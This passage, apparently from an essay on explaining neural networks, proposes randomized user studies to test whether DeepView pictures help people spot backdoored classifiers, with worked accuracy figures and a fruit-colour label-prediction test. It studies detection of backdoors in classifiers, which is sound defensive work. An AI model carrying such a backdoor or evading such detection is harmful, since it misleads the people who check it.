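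None of these tests shows whether a picture helps people, which Subhash and colleagues treat as the ultimate measure of an explanation. Researchers could test this by asking participants to identify the unsafe networks in a set where half have backdoors. One group would get DeepView pictures, a control group would get the same images with a table of errors, and another group could get an ordinary UMAP layout. Participants would be assigned at random so that the more skilled ones don't end up mostly in one group.

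The clean networks are essential, because a participant who calls every network unsafe finds all the backdoors. Suppose the DeepView group flags 80% of the backdoored networks and 60% of the clean ones, while the group with the table flags 60% of the backdoored networks and 10% of the clean ones. The DeepView group finds more backdoors, but it judges 60% of all networks correctly, compared with 75% for the other group.

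Another test would be to ask participants to predict a network's labels for inputs where the likely reasons would give different labels, such as red bananas and yellow apples. People who saw only the identical pictures of the two fruit models couldn't tell the models apart, so averaged over both models, they would be right about exactly half of these fruits. A control group that could change the colour of a single apple and see the new label would have enough information to get all of them right.
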